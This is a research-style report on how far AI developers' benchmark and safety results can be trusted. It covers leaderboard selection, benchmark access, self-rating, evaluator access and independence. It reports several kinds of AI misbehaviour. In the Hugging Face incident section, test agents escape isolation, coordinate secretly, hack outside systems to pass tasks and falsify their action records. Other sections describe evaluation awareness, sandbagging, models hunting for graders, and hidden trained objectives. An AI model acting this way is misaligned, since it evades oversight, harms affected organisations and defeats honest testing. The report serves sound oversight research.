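Developers can also test several versions of a model and publish only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found this practice on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. Meta tested 27 private variants there before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in early 2025. Neither had to publish the scores of the variants it rejected.

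This raises the published score even if the variants are equally good. If each has a true score of $\beta$, and chance moves the measured scores with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the best of $N$ scores is on average

$$\beta + c_N\sigma,$$

where $c_N$ is about 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten and 2.0 for 27 if the chance variation follows a normal distribution.

The researchers tested this by secretly submitting two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had an uncertainty of about 20 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 points if those ranges were 95% intervals. Publishing the better of two identical copies would then raise the reported score by about 6 points on average, and publishing the best of 27 would raise it by about 22.

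The leaderboard's operator, now called Arena, replied that the two copies' intervals overlapped, so the difference was noise. That is true, but a developer who picks the best score still benefits from noise. Arena also pointed out, more convincingly, that the paper's larger estimates came from a simulation and depended on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. The paper is also inconsistent, giving a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena's own estimate was a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrived.

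Testing variants can also help a developer find a better model. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, a gap that chance would produce only about 3% of the time. Publishing the higher score is reasonable if customers get that version, but with Llama 4 they didn't. Willison (2025) quotes Arena as saying Meta should have made clear that it had customised the submitted version to appeal to human voters. Meta denied artificially boosting its scores, but Forlini reports that Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted the company had "fudged" the results.

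Several of the paper's authors disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The paper proposed that Arena publish every score permanently and limit private testing, for example to three variants at a time.

Arena made different changes. Its April policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires a developer that lists a model before its public release to confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest the model. Arena treats scores from private tests as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. If the old votes stay in the calculation, adding 2,000 new votes to 2,000 old ones would only halve the bias.

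Arena's later policy still lets developers test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before its test is complete. Readers still can't see how many variants a developer rejected. Arena also continues to give developers conversations from private tests, which they can use to improve their models. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on the related Arena-Hard benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that an LLM judge grades that benchmark, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

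### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

A developer that has seen a test's questions beforehand may have an advantage. FrontierMath is a set of very hard maths problems from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI paid for it, but Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to say so and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about the arrangement.

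After people complained, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI owned 300 of the problems and would have the solutions to all but 50. In a reply to the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the problems. The Decoder quotes Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, as saying he believed OpenAI's reported results but that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for them until it had tested the model on the held-out problems.

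Epoch AI has since published such comparisons. *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that on the three easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the 237 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the 53 others. The 95% interval for that gap runs from about −5 to 25 percentage points, which is consistent with no advantage or a large one. On the hardest tier, Tier 4, the model did better on problems OpenAI hadn't seen (55% of 20) than on those it had (25% of 28). An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems across two runs, five of which were held out from OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

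Errors in the FrontierMath benchmark may have distorted scores more than OpenAI's access did. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Tier 4 now has 43 problems, 41 of them private.

OpenAI's reported score of 97.6% for Astra matches 40 correct answers out of 41. At least 13 of the 41 should be problems OpenAI hadn't seen, because Epoch AI had held out 20 and removed only seven from the whole tier. Astra could have missed at most one of these 13, so access to the other problems can't explain its score. The small number of problems also helps explain why Anthropic's Fable 5.1, a rival model, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83% in OpenAI's announcement. These scores match 36, 32 and 34 correct answers, so the drop of nearly ten points came from only four problems.

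### When a company's model rates the company's work

Developers also use their own models to measure their progress. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so self-preference could affect it.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to bring in outside evaluators from several organisations, give them access comparable to what its internal risk teams have, and have them monitor figures like this one. The most direct test would be for people who know the work to rate a sample of it independently.

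If the rater correctly identifies 90% of the work Claude led and 90% of the work people led, the earlier formula for judge errors implies that a reported 26% means a true share of 20%. That rater would also have reported at least 10% in February, but the published figure was under 1%. The increase is therefore easier to trust than the exact level, provided the same rater assessed both months in the same way and the work didn't become harder to classify.

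Usage records can confirm some of a model's ratings. Anthropic had a model classify about 400,000 sessions with its coding product, Claude Code, and the model's labels agreed with usage records on code changes over 90% of the time. These records can show that a file changed, but not whether the change was good. For a January report on AI and the economy, Anthropic (2026) also had Claude rate how successful Claude had been in users' conversations, which is much harder to check against a log.

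*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports an outside estimate, from METR, that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR believed that help from AI was a large part of the reason. This fits with Claude doing more of the work, but it doesn't confirm the 26%, because METR estimated the speed of progress rather than Claude's share. METR also relied on company data and staff interviews, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as most informative.

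Asking staff instead is not easy. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites METR's earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from similar surveys. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that evidence on this subject comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company disclosures.

### How far to discount a developer's results

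Developers have advantages as testers. They can test a model before anyone else has it, turn off its safeguards and examine every checkpoint. They also know how to get its best performance, which is important in a safety test because a badly configured model can look harmless. And they can work quickly, whereas METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 11 weeks. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the AI company Snorkel AI, told Forlini he wasn't surprised that Astra's scores changed, because the model and its settings often change in the last days before a launch.

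Customers and investors may also sue a developer over false claims, and journalists may notice them, as Forlini did within about a day of Astra's launch. But these risks deter false statements more than selective true ones, like the 2% in the invented example.

The case for discounting developers' results starts from the fact that developers clearly benefit from high scores, which help them win customers and recruit engineers. It is less clear which result a company would prefer when the same number can both promote its model and raise concern about it, as with the share of Anthropic's research done by Claude.

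The argument also depends on developers being able to change results through choices readers don't see, and there is strong evidence that they can. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score depended heavily on the software around the model, and most published results in Reuel and colleagues' database are reported without even basic settings.

There is less evidence that developers regularly use this freedom in their own favour. Meta's Llama 4 is the clearest case. Some of OpenAI's changes favoured its own models, but others did not, including some that raised the scores of Anthropic's models on a medical benchmark. Developers can also bias results without being dishonest. If staff recheck only disappointing results, they will mostly find errors that made the model look worse, and the average score will be too high even if every correction is right.

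Finally, the argument assumes that nobody else will correct the result. This assumption is often wrong for public benchmarks, which outsiders can run themselves. It is more plausible for internal tests such as OpenAI's hallucination benchmark, because outsiders have neither the questions nor the grader.

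## What external evaluators are allowed to see

Outside evaluators can correct a developer's result only if they see enough to notice what is wrong with it. In the invented example, the organisation that confirmed the 2% figure could have found the harmful answers that the judge missed by having someone read all the answers, which required no special access. It would have needed the company's test records to find the three unpublished runs, and training records or a candid employee to learn whether the developer had trained the model against the same judge.

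### Kinds of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three kinds, which are access to the model itself, information about it, and time. The table uses finer categories because an evaluator can have plenty of one kind of access and almost none of another.

| Kind of access | Narrow | Wide |
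|---|---|---|
| The model | Its answers only (black-box) | Some internals, such as the probabilities it gives to words (grey-box), or all of them, with the ability to retrain it (white-box) |
| Safeguards | The version customers use | A version that doesn't refuse, with its filters off |
| Training data and records | None | Checkpoints, data and logs from training runs |
| Company documents and staff | Published reports | Unredacted reports, internal reviews and interviews |
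| Computing power | A customer's usage limits | Enough to run thousands of long tests |
| Time | None before release | More than 20 working days |

Access to a version of the model without safeguards is useful even to an evaluator who sees only answers. If the public model refuses to write an attack on a computer network, the evaluator can't tell whether the model could write one without its safeguards.

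External evaluators often have little time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Computing power can also be expensive. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI while investigating a single incident.

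### Levels of access and levels of confidence

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to give external evaluators "appropriate" access. This may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but the code doesn't explain what each involves. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed an access level for each. The table applies their levels to a test of whether a model can carry out a particular cyberattack. Its conclusions are illustrative and don't come from their paper.

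| Level | What evaluators get | A conclusion it can support | A conclusion it can't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (best practice) | Answers and minimal information | The model can carry out the attack, because it did so in the test | The model can't carry out the attack, because it failed in the test |
| AL2 (state of the art) | Some internals and substantial information | The developer's low score was not due to poor tools or a weak prompt | Nobody could bring out the skill by retraining the model |
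| AL3 (more innovative) | Full internals and comprehensive information | Skilled testers retrained the model and it still failed | The company would notice if its own staff misused the model |

One success proves that a model can do something, but failures are harder to interpret. If a model fails a task 300 times out of 300, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, and that limit applies only to the prompts and tools the testers used. Deeper access lets testers try more ways of getting the model to succeed, so failure is stronger evidence that it can't do the task.

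Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for large jumps in ability, and AL3 when a decision to release a model depends on the result. They expect the standards to change over time.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, also published in January, grade the confidence that an audit provides rather than the access it gets. Their scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs) rises as auditors take less on trust:

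- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. Auditors can describe how a particular system behaved, but they rely heavily on what the company tells them, so they can't vouch for the company as a whole.
- **AAL-2** adds more non-public information and covers risks across the company. It could support a finding that a company follows its own safety policy, but not that the company has hidden nothing important.
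- **AAL-3** would remove more of the remaining assumptions, though it still could not rule out serious deception.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company. It would not make their findings permanent, because a change to the model or the software around it can make a correct finding out of date within days.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4. For now, readers of even a good audit still have to trust the company to some extent.

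### How much access an audit needs

Developers resist giving auditors access, so it matters how much each kind of access improves an audit. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured this by training small neural networks to act as auditors in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*. They varied how much of a model's internals the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large the auditor was. They repeated each combination 64 times, on three tasks.

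The first task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people:

$$\Delta = \left|E[f(x) \mid a=1] - E[f(x) \mid a=0]\right|,$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's prediction for person $x$ and $a$ marks the person's group. If the model's average prediction is 0.60 for one group and 0.45 for the other, the gap is 0.15. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with gaps of different sizes. With a reasonably large auditor, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Seeing the models' internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, probably because the gap is a fact about outputs, and an auditor can estimate it from outputs alone.

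The second task was to catch a dishonest developer. The auditor sent a query, and the developer sometimes returned the model's response to a different query. An auditor's score was the chance that it would rate a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Auditors that saw only the model's yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.5, however many queries they made. Access to the model's raw score and internal layers raised the auditors' average score to about 0.69, a large improvement, but an auditor at that level would still make many mistakes.

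The third task was to detect lies told by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Auditors without access to internal layers scored 0.90 after training on 3,000 labelled transcripts. Auditors that also had access to the layer nearest the output scored 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Access to deeper layers added almost nothing on average.

The auditors learned to detect lies from examples in which a prompt had told the model to deceive. When Goyal and colleagues tested them on lies that arose in other ways, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For two of the models, auditors did no better than guessing when the model gave a worse answer because the user had stated a harmful purpose. Seeing hidden layers made auditors slightly worse at detecting this kind of lie, perhaps because the auditors had learned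 details specific to the lies in their training data.

These results support giving different auditors different kinds of access. A regulator checking for discrimination may learn more from a million queries than from a model's internals, whereas an auditor who suspects that the developer is tampering with responses needs access to the internals. But the exact numbers are a poor guide to real audits. The first two tasks used tiny models, and "computing power" meant the size of the auditor's network rather than the computation needed to run tests. Some of the charts also show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which overstates the auditors' performance, just as publishing only the best of many variants overstates a model's.

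Goyal and colleagues also cite a 2025 exercise closer to a real audit. Researchers trained a hidden objective into a language model, and teams tried to find it. A team with the model's weights and training data found it, while a team that could only send queries did not.

### When the test takes place

Most external tests have examined a model's final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that these tests miss risks from the company's own use of the model, which can start long before release. It argues that they also miss weaknesses in the company's procedures, such as monitoring that doesn't cover every use. The paper's main example is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

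OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how OpenAI tested the hacking skills of several models, with reduced safeguards, in environments that should have isolated them. Trying to get a passing score, the AI agents found a way to leave each other messages, reached the internet, and broke into systems at Hugging Face and OpenAI. About 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to do honestly because of mistakes in the benchmark.

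The behaviour began well before the attack. OpenAI started training the model mainly responsible in May or June, and an agent first left a note for others during a training run on 12 May. Later that month, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. But the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in.

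OpenAI never meant to release that model, so a pre-release test of its final checkpoint would never have taken place. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, played a smaller part in the incident. METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the same day that agents in OpenAI's internal systems gained administrator access to the server they were using to exchange messages.

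An evaluator inside the company in May could have seen the early messages, but might not have understood them any better than OpenAI's staff did. The incident is strong evidence that late testing misses things, but weaker evidence that earlier outside testing would have prevented the attack.

In the investigation that followed, two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices and answered seven agreed questions. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. METR gives the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the records it reviewed were from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the earlier events in training, the later break-in at OpenAI or the company's response. According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigators also could not query the main model involved. They could therefore describe the attack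 in detail but not trace its causes back through training.

More time on site clearly improved the investigation. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice to answer questions about its data and give them more complete records. They learned only on the third visit that a name they had thought referred to a phase of the agents' project belonged to one of the agents. According to The Decoder, METR has said that fully investigating such an incident, including finding which training runs encouraged the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

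### Models that notice they are being tested

A model can distinguish testing from real use and adapt its behaviour, for example by acting more safely during tests. Apollo Research (2026) calls this evaluation awareness. If this happens, an evaluator who sees only the model's answers will record its good behaviour accurately but wrongly conclude that it behaves the same way in real use.

The published figures are about a year old. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) put awareness at 1% to 2% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Models searched for the grading program during tests and reasoned about what it would reward. Covert harmful behaviour increased when their awareness of the test was removed and decreased when it was added. This is stronger evidence than the rates alone because it shows that awareness affects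 behaviour.

Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 20.6% of runs, the measured rate will be about 4%, which is close to 5%. If it suspects a test in 90% of runs, the measured rate will be 0.5%. The true share of runs in which a model suspects a test could be well above the published figures if they count only suspicion that the model writes down, since it may notice a test without saying so.

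Evaluators who can read a model's written reasoning can find the runs in which it mentions the test and analyse them separately. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, points out that much of what researchers know about sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) comes from reading this reasoning. It warns that competition may push developers towards designs whose reasoning people can't read. Access to the model's internals would then matter more, because evaluators could look in its layers for signs of test awareness and see what happens when they suppress those signs. The lie-detection results suggest caution here too, since a detector trained on one kind of deception can fail on another.

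### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports rely mainly on information from Anthropic's documents and staff. For the first review, in 2025, METR received an unredacted copy of the report and a draft review by an internal Anthropic team. Anthropic also answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. METR still had to assume that many of the answers were given in good faith.

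The later reviews have been narrower. METR (2026) examined only the section on the risks of automating AI research in Anthropic's February report, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report afterwards. METR reviewed two sections of the August report separately, one on misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings and one on automated research. These reviews can show whether the evidence Anthropic supplied supports an argument, but they provide little information about the rest of the report.

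METR has also tested monitoring systems from the inside. One of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 looking for weaknesses in part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October, METR reported that a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI had found several new vulnerabilities.

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to host embedded evaluators with access like that of employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give further details.

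| Organisation | What it will examine | Terms | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months | OpenAI selects the models and checkpoints |
| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Its researchers work inside OpenAI | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own staff |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run | The first phase covers no other run |
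| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site | It covers only tests done after the main training |

OpenAI also made a preliminary agreement with METR for another assessment of its monitoring. The four organisations can get checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff, depending on what each assessment needs. This is far more than external evaluators usually receive. Six people working for four months put in roughly 500 working days in total, while the team that investigated the Hugging Face incident had at most 18 on site.

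The programme also gives evaluators less access than Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes it as much more restrictive than "employee level" access. An employee can follow an unexpected lead into another project, but these evaluators would have to ask. Mowshowitz agrees that the programme falls short, but welcomes it because OpenAI is doing it voluntarily and the partners are credible.

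Limits on access matter most for negative claims, and three of the four claims that Apollo Research is checking are negative: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, and that models have not attempted it inside the company. A single counterexample would disprove any of these, and Apollo might find one in a small selection of records. To support them, it would need to see nearly everything relevant. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that this might prevent a definite finding.

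*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter. OpenAI's pilots are shorter, and a model can change a great deal after a six-week visit ends. GovAI also wants assessments to cover the security controls and permissions for a company's internal agents, which failed in July.

### Security and confidentiality

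Developers have real reasons to limit access, and Charnock and colleagues describe several. An evaluator who can retrain a model or study its filters may learn how to defeat them, and that knowledge would help attackers if it leaked. Word probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. Someone could misuse a version of the model that lacks safeguards. Evaluators who work with several companies might also carry ideas from one to another.

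A small evaluator holding the secrets of several AI companies would be an obvious target for attackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers stole a key to the account it uses for public models, and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

Other industries already use practical safeguards against many of these risks. Companies can give evaluators temporary accounts, record what they do, and have them read sensitive documents on site. Evaluators can run approved analyses of a model's internals through a controlled interface, without holding a copy of the model. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine such safeguards for remote evaluations. GovAI argues that embedded assessments can combine deeper access with stronger security. Charnock and colleagues say that newer methods, which analyse a model without revealing it, must become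 more efficient before developers can rely on them at scale.

The precautions also take up staff time, which is scarce around a release. Standard terms would leave each company and evaluator with less to negotiate.

Confidentiality also matters to evaluators, because a developer that sees their private test questions can train on them, intentionally or not. This was the concern about OpenAI's access to FrontierMath. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that any arrangement has to protect both sides. Protecting the evaluator is harder on the developer's premises, because the evaluator's questions and methods pass through the developer's computers.

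Apollo Research suggests that an independent party could review sensitive material and publish only its conclusion. This protects the developer's secrets and adds some credibility. But readers can't see the evidence, so they must trust the evaluator's methods instead of trusting the developer.

### Why access is not evidence

Companies may cite the presence of outside evaluators as a sign of safety before those evaluators have found anything. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or their findings have little influence on decisions. A report that evaluators had "full access" doesn't show which records they opened, what they looked for, or how likely their methods were to find it.

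The Hugging Face investigation shows that evaluators can find it hard to get reliable evidence even from records they are allowed to see. OpenAI supplied more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 long records of agents' actions and reasoning. Three people could not read all of this, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. The investigation therefore depended on automated graders too. The agents under investigation had also worked out how to make it look as if they had run a different command, and METR found small falsifications of this kind in roughly 7% of the records it evaluated.

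## Whether external evaluators are free to report what they find

Even an evaluator that has seen everything can help readers only if it can publish what it found. In one version of the invented example, an outside organisation found a harmful-answer rate of 5%, and the developer cut the figure from the report. A developer can also influence what evaluators report indirectly, by choosing them, paying them and deciding whether to invite them back.

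### The parts of independence

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) calls an evaluation independent if the evaluators can use their own judgement and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their computers, data and funding. It also says they must be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep working over time. The table breaks these conditions into five questions.

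| Question | How the answer can distort what the public learns |
|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | The developer picks a group that studies only the risks it handles well |
| Who pays? | The evaluator softens its criticism to keep a client |
| Who edits the report? | The developer removes the evidence that makes a finding convincing |
| Who can end the work? | The developer withdraws access after an awkward question |
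| Where do staff come from and go to? | An assessor owns shares in the developer or hopes to work there |

The collapse of the energy company Enron in the early 2000s is the standard example of how payment can compromise an auditor. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from it in consulting fees, and ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) argues that AI evaluators are exposed to the same pressure because many are small and could come to depend on one company's contracts. Some of their staff may also come from AI companies and still hold shares they can't yet sell.

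Free computing power creates a weaker kind of dependence. Adan and colleagues studied 12 African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control the infrastructure were at most partly independent. They count a company's donated credits as only partial control because the company can withdraw them. By that standard, METR had only partial control of its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, which ran on free credits from OpenAI.

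An evaluator can be honest and competent and still leave the public with a false impression. Suppose the developer in the example lets an organisation test two models, one that it sells and a newer one that only its own staff use. The organisation reads every answer and finds that 2% of the first model's answers and 9% of the second's are harmful. Its contract lets it publish results only for released models, so it reports only the 2%. An employee also mentions that the developer is struggling to make the newer model refuse, but the organisation can't publish this unless the developer confirms it, and the developer declines. Everything in the published report is correct, but the hospital group reads it and concludes that the developer has the problem under control.

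The same thing can happen across many reports. Suppose 10 of 20 evaluations find a serious problem, and 5 of those 10 stay confidential. Readers see 10 good results and 5 bad ones, so serious problems appear to turn up in a third of evaluations rather than half.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic let evaluators publish

Both restrictions in that example resemble terms that OpenAI has agreed with evaluators in 2026. Its earlier terms were stricter. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes the company's contracts for testing models before release. One excerpt required evaluators to get written approval before publishing anything. It also made confidential the outputs of unreleased models and whatever evaluators produced by using them. Another made the terms of the agreement confidential, so an evaluator bound by it could not freely tell readers what it had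 agreed to leave out.

OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and it approved several critical kinds of work, including an Apollo Research report on its o1 model. It offered to pay all its assessors, though some declined, and never made payment depend on the result. Even so, readers of those reports had to assume that OpenAI had used its veto only for the reasons it gave.

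The pilots that OpenAI announced in November 2026 give evaluators more freedom. According to Apollo Research's summary of its terms, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way, but it can report that OpenAI refused to attest.

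The rule about employees has a reasonable purpose, since staff can be wrong or talk about work that isn't theirs. But it restricts Apollo most when an employee's word is the only evidence, as it might be for a decision made in a meeting. With a written record, Apollo could establish the point without OpenAI's help.

Transluce has editorial control of its report, with two exceptions. OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and "other non-public information", and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction matters because Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and the Hugging Face incident began with a model that OpenAI never meant to release. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company, will still receive the full findings.

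Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed similar terms in a September 2026 essay. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that evaluators embedded at Anthropic would have the right to publish. The company could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but it too could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

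This promise is hard to enforce, because unfavourable findings are often also confidential. If an evaluator discovers that a training method taught a model to deceive, the method is probably a trade secret. The company can honestly cite secrecy, and nobody can tell whether it would have redacted a flattering result on the same grounds. Lilian Edwards, a professor of law quoted by Krywko, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks a proposal that begins by reserving the right to redact has already failed.

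Some redactions are justified because the details would help attackers or expose customers. The evaluator's right to describe the effect of redactions is a better safeguard than a promise about the motives for them, because readers can see the evaluator use that right. METR described the effect of redactions in its October assessment of Anthropic. Apollo complained about the narrowed pilot, as EconoTimes reported, less than three weeks after OpenAI announced it.

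### The evaluators' own conditions

In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter to the leading AI companies. The table compares the letter's main demands with OpenAI's terms for Transluce, which have been published more fully than the terms of the other pilots.

| What the signatories want | Terms of the Transluce pilot | Met? |
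|---|---|---|
| No payment that depends on findings, and no other significant business with the company | Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing and equipment | Yes |
| Several organisations with different expertise across a range of risks | Four organisations, all working on alignment, safeguards or monitoring | Partly |
| Openness about methods, access and terms | Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions | Yes |
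| Time-limited redaction, only for critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property | OpenAI can also request the removal of other non-public information, and results on internal-only models stay private | No |
| Prompt, unfiltered contact with the company's board | A board committee gets the unredacted findings, and Transluce can go to it directly if other routes fail | Mostly |
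| Protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding | Transluce's announcement mentions none | Unclear |
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | A handful of models and selected tests, with anything more at OpenAI's discretion | No |

The wording on redaction is the largest gap because almost everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public. OpenAI might redact sparingly, but the contract doesn't require it to.

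OpenAI also has influence over Transluce outside the clauses on publication. It approves each staff member Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The two organisations also intend to carry out a larger assessment in early 2027, but have not yet agreed the details. Transluce will therefore be finishing its first report at about the time it negotiates access for the second. An evaluator in that position may consider how OpenAI will react to its report, even if OpenAI makes no threats.

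The letter refers to a more detailed standard, AEF-1, which the same forum published in 2025 under the title *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, the standard has requirements of several kinds:

- **Access.** Evaluators can at least send the model whatever queries they like, and ideally can examine its internals. Transluce will meet the minimum for the models it gets, and can also read their unedited reasoning.
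- **Resources.** Evaluators have enough time and computing power to explore and to repeat tests. Whether six weeks is enough will depend on how much OpenAI's records contain.
- **Autonomy.** Evaluators control the scope, the methods and the presentation of results. Transluce controls the presentation apart from redactions, but it agreed the scope with OpenAI.

AEF-1 also requires evaluators to have a policy on disclosing vulnerabilities. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce warns developers in advance about security vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit and that have a feasible technical fix. It treats most flaws in a model's behaviour differently, because a delay protects users only if the developer can make good use of the time. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's seven principles for assessors include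 time to fix findings before publication, which is a broader condition than Transluce's.

Transluce, METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio have begun using AEF-1, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot. A report that lists the conditions an evaluation failed to meet is still useful, because readers then know the evaluation's limitations. However, the standard does not bind companies, and it comes from the evaluators. They have good reasons to want wide access and freedom to publish, but less reason to be strict about their own competence.

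### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In early October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

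The two sides disagree about the reason for the dismissals. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct, but the company gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

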